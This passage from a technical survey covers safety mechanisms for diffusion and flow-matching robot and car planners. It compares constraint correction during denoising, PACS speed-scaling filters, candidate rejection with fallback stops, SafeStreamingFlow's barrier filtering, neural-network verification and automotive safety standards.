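| Relaxed correction, closed form | 7 ms | 0.01 | 1.544 | 36% |
| Relaxed correction, last ten steps only | 11 ms | 0.01 | 1.527 | 39% |

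The corrections kept every waypoint out of the obstacles and hardly changed the score. But using a numerical solver increases the time for a full plan from 1.5 seconds to about 27. A closed-form solution reduces this to 1.8 seconds, but it handles only one or two constraints at a time, so the engineer must merge the constraints or keep the two most violated. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that diffusion is still too slow for real robots.

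The last column shows a more serious problem, trapped points, which are waypoints stuck on an obstacle's boundary, far from their neighbors. Suppose an unfinished path runs through the van, with one waypoint 0.1 meters to the left of its center and the next 0.1 meters to the right. The correction pushes them apart until each is two meters from the center. Both waypoints are now safe, but the path between them still goes through the van. The relaxed version permits violations early in denoising and enforces the constraint only later, which gives the network time to move the path to one side, but it still fails in over a third of plans.

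Ravish, Kushwaha and colleagues, in *MA-SafeDiffuser*, extend the method to several agents that plan together.

### When there are no steps to correct

A one-step student turns noise directly into a finished plan, so it has no unfinished plan to correct, while a two-step student has one. SafeDiffuser's correction could still run once on the one-step student's finished plan, and for the van a single correction is enough to move each waypoint to a safe offset. In a long sampler, later network evaluations can adjust the rest of the path around a corrected waypoint. A one-step student has no later evaluations, so any jump the correction creates stays in the path.

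Yang, Jang and Han (2025), in *SafeFlowMatcher*, argue against correcting unfinished plans, because the robot never executes them and the corrections distort the final path. Their flow-matching planner first produces a complete path in one step, without constraints. It then refines that path in a second phase, using a barrier condition and a weakened version of the flow network's velocity that fades to zero by the end.

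In their maze tests, this left no traps in 100 trials, while the SafeDiffuser variants had traps in 69 to 100 percent of trials. Their definition of a trap is broader than *SafeDiffuser*'s. With four correction steps and the closed-form solution, a plan took 23 ms, compared with 1,208 ms for SafeDiffuser. Each step takes about 4.7 ms in both methods, so the 50-fold speedup comes entirely from running five steps instead of 256.

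This approach suits a fast flow model better than a distilled student. The second phase needs the flow network's velocity at every correction step, and a student that has learned only the jump from noise to plan cannot provide that velocity. An engineer using such a student would have to run the teacher model on the car's computer for the corrections or rely on the barrier condition alone.

Engineers can also put the check in training, after the planner, or in a separate backup:

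| Replacement | What it needs | Added time while driving | Guarantee | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety term in the student's training | A penalty or safe examples | None | None | Rare or unfamiliar scenes |
| Filter on the student's actions | Obstacle positions and a model of the machine | Often under 1 ms per check | Safety, if the model's assumptions hold | Wrong assumptions, no safe action left, or the machine gets stuck |
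| Scorer that rejects candidates | Several plans and predictions of other road users | Grows with the number of plans | The chosen plan passed the test | All candidates share an error |
| Fallback maneuver | A safe stop or similar plan, prepared in advance | Small | A safe action when the planner is late, if the assumptions hold | Stopping is itself dangerous |

### Safety learned in training

The student's loss can include a penalty such as $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\max(0,-b)]$, which is positive only for plans that enter a forbidden region. Because the penalty is an average, the trained student can still violate the constraint in one scene out of 10,000 if avoiding that violation would make its plans slightly worse in the other scenes. Adding a constraint also requires retraining the student, whereas SafeDiffuser can apply a new one immediately.

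Distilling from a SafeDiffuser teacher does not transfer the guarantee either. Xiao and colleagues found that a diffusion model can violate a constraint that all of its training data satisfies. The steepness bound from the previous section gives one reason. A continuous student that sends some plans to each side of the van must also put a few in between, even if the teacher never does.

### A filter that slows the robot down

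A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors and changes any action that could lead to harm. It checks only the action, so the same filter can work with a slow teacher or a fast student.

Many filters steer the robot away from danger. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, point out that this can push it into positions that never occurred in the demonstrations, where the policy behaves unpredictably. Their filter, PACS, keeps the robot on the path that the policy chose and changes only its speed:

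1. PACS turns the policy's action chunk into a smooth trajectory, which takes about 5 ms.
2. Up to 1,000 times a second, it considers a short piece of that trajectory followed by a stop along the same path.
3. It computes every position that the robot and any nearby person could reach during this motion, allowing for measurement errors and a maximum human speed.
4. If the two regions don't overlap, the robot executes the short piece. Otherwise it carries out the last stop that passed the check.

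The robot therefore always has a verified way to stop, provided it starts in a safe state. For tasks that involve touching a person, PACS permits contact if the robot's energy stays below an injury threshold.

Römer and colleagues tested PACS on a real arm that sorted blocks next to a person, took blocks from a hand and fed a dummy face. They used a ten-step diffusion policy and, for the handover task, also a ten-step flow-matching policy, with 30 attempts in each setting. Without PACS, the robot violated the safety rules 56 percent of the time. Violations included collisions and moments when the robot was moving too fast for a possible contact to be safe. With PACS, there were no violations, and the average success rate was 80 percent, compared with 79 percent without it. In the sorting task, PACS succeeded 80 percent of the time, while a filter using barrier functions succeeded 43 percent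 of the time. Each check took 0.20 ms with PACS and 0.64 ms with the barrier filter.

In simulation with the safety stops turned off, converting the policy's motions into PACS's joint-space trajectories lowered its success rate from 91 percent to 70 percent. Turning the stops on gave 69 to 72 percent, so almost all of the loss came from the conversion.

PACS works best when the obstacle moves away. If a path leads into a parked van, a filter of this kind stops the car behind the van and keeps it there until the planner produces another path. A deterministic student given the same scene will produce the same path again.

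### Rejecting plans and falling back

A planner that samples several candidate paths can discard the unsafe ones. The critic in Reddy and colleagues' two-step student ranks 32 paths but does not reject any, so the car follows the highest-scoring path even if all 32 are dangerous. A safety check needs a minimum standard and a fallback for when no candidate meets it.

The scorer can be a learned critic, which gives no safety guarantee, or a rule-based checker that simulates each path to look for collisions. The checker can rule out a collision only if other road users move as predicted. Sampling more candidates does not help when they all share the same error. If the perception system misses a pedestrian, all 32 paths may go through that person, and the scorer will not flag any of them.

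The car therefore needs a fallback that does not depend on the sampler. As in PACS, it should compute and check the fallback before it commits to the next piece of its plan. For a car that brakes at $a$ and may have to wait a time $T$ for a new plan, stopping requires a clear distance of

$$d \ge vT + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

At 50 km/h with $a = 8$ m/s², this distance is 13.5 meters for a planner that takes 100.91 ms and 12.3 meters for one that takes 18.41 ms. With 13 meters of clear road, the car with the slow planner would have to brake at once, while the car with the fast planner could wait one more cycle. Distillation therefore reduces unnecessary stops even when the fallback is equally safe for both planners.

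A robot arm can usually stop wherever it is, but a car that stops in a fast lane or on a railway crossing creates a new danger. The car's fallback may therefore need to include pulling over, and that maneuver requires its own check.

### Checking only the next action

*Safe Streaming Flow Planning by Aligning Sampling Dynamics with Execution Dynamics* (Jang, Ancha and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a planner that again applies the safety filter during generation. In this method, SafeStreamingFlow, each network evaluation advances the plan by one moment of real time instead of removing noise from the whole plan. A feedback controller turns the predicted next state into a command, and a barrier filter corrects that command before the robot executes it.

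Acceleration changes a vehicle's speed first and its position later. In the paper's basic model, the current command first affects the position two time steps ahead. The filter therefore requires

$$h_{k+2} \ge (2-p-q)\,h_{k+1} - (1-p)(1-q)\,h_k ,$$

where $h_k$ is the barrier value at step $k$, and $p$ and $q$ set how quickly the robot may approach an obstacle. In the maze tests, $p=0.15$ and $q=0.08$. If $h$ has not changed over the last step, it may fall by at most 1.2 percent in the next one.

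A planner like SafeDiffuser corrects every waypoint at every denoising step. For a maze path with 384 waypoints, generated in 256 denoising steps, it makes 98,304 corrections, while SafeStreamingFlow makes at most 384. The time spent on corrections fell by less, from 9.1 to 1.7 seconds per path, because planners like SafeDiffuser can solve many corrections in parallel.

Jang and colleagues compared the methods in simulation, with 100 runs per setting. In the hopper task, a one-legged robot has to keep its body below a ceiling.

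| Planner | Large maze: goal reached without violation | Hopper: runs with a violation | Hopper: time per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDiffuser | 13% | 85% | 1,012 ms |
| SafeFlowMatcher | 24% | 99% | 830 ms |
| SafeStreamingFlow | 76%, or 88% with feedback | 0% | 7.3 ms |

The older methods' hopper plans all satisfied the constraint, but the robot did not follow them exactly. SafeStreamingFlow starts from the robot's actual state at each step and takes 7.3 ms, just within the task's 8 ms control period. The comparison is convincing partly because SafeStreamingFlow and SafeFlowMatcher share three authors. In the maze, the older methods ran without feedback, so the fairer comparison is with the 76 percent also reached without it. A classical search on the known map reached 85 percent.

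Without feedback, SafeStreamingFlow has the same weakness as the older methods. On one simulated racetrack, its planned paths cleared an obstacle by 6 to 12 centimeters, but the car strayed about 17 centimeters from those paths, and 20 percent of runs entered the forbidden area.

The guarantee also requires that a safe command exist at every step, which Jang and colleagues do not prove. In the large maze, the solver failed on about one step in 800, and a few runs violated the constraint. The filter looks only two steps ahead, so a car moving too fast toward a hidden obstacle could reach a point where no command is safe. Jang and colleagues have not tested the method on a real robot.

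SafeStreamingFlow also gives only one plan for a given start and goal. Adding a little noise to the starting position split 50 plans between two routes around a wall, with 43 on one side and 7 on the other.

### Is a deterministic controller safer?

A deterministic policy is easier to test because, if a car hits something, engineers can replay the recorded observation and get the same plan. Suppose a random policy plans badly in 1 percent of draws for some scene. A test with 100 draws has a 37 percent chance of missing the fault, and engineers need about 300 draws for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. On the road, a car that makes ten independent plans a second has about a 40 percent chance of making at least one bad plan during a five-second maneuver.

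Much of this advantage is available without a deterministic policy. If the car records the random numbers it used, engineers can replay a random planner too. (On graphics cards, small rounding differences can affect both kinds of planner.)

A neural-network verifier tries to prove that no input in a given range produces a forbidden output, whereas a test checks only one input at a time. A one-pass network is much easier to verify than a sampler that runs its network ten times in sequence, because uncertainty about the output grows with each pass. A one-step student that takes noise as an input also runs in a single pass. The verifier can treat the noise as extra inputs with a limited range, although a few hundred extra inputs make the proof much harder.

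Network size limits what verifiers can prove. A standard test case is a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with five inputs and 300 hidden units. The policy SRPO runs at deployment is close to that size, but the Koopman student and OneDP are far larger, with millions of parameters. Verifiers can handle image networks with millions of parameters, but usually only for tiny changes to a given image, which is far from proving that a car is safe in every street scene.

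The time a proof takes matters less, because engineers can run it before the car is on the road. In a series of queries from one benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the tools that found an answer took about 6 to 18 seconds, and some tools found none. Every answer was a counterexample, an input for which the network breaks the rule.

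A verifier would also find a counterexample in the van example, because a continuous deterministic policy that passes the van on the left for some inputs and on the right for others must hit it for some input in between. The engineer has to restrict the policy to one side, or add a switch or filter outside the network, before a proof can succeed.

If a deterministic policy produces a bad plan for a scene, every car running the same software will produce that plan whenever the scene recurs, and there will be no alternative if a filter rejects it. The deterministic policy is therefore safer only if testing finds faults before release and a separate fallback handles those that testing misses.

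### Timing and repeatability in safety standards

ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards caused by faults in electrical and electronic systems. Under the standard, developers should estimate an upper limit on the software's execution time and consider timing faults such as blocked or deadlocked programs. The standard also uses a fault-tolerant time interval, the shortest time between a fault and a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. If that interval is 500 ms and a monitor takes 100 ms to notice that the planner has stopped, the fallback has at most 400 ms to bring the car into a safe state, however low the planner's average latency is.

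A planner that gives the same output for the same input makes it easier to show that a test covers what the car will do, though the standard does not generally require this. A random planner needs recorded seeds or many repeated tests to provide similar evidence.

A planner can also meet every deadline, run as designed and still steer into a van because it averages two maneuvers. ISO 21448 covers such hazards, which come from the limits of the design rather than from a fault. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for AI in road vehicles.
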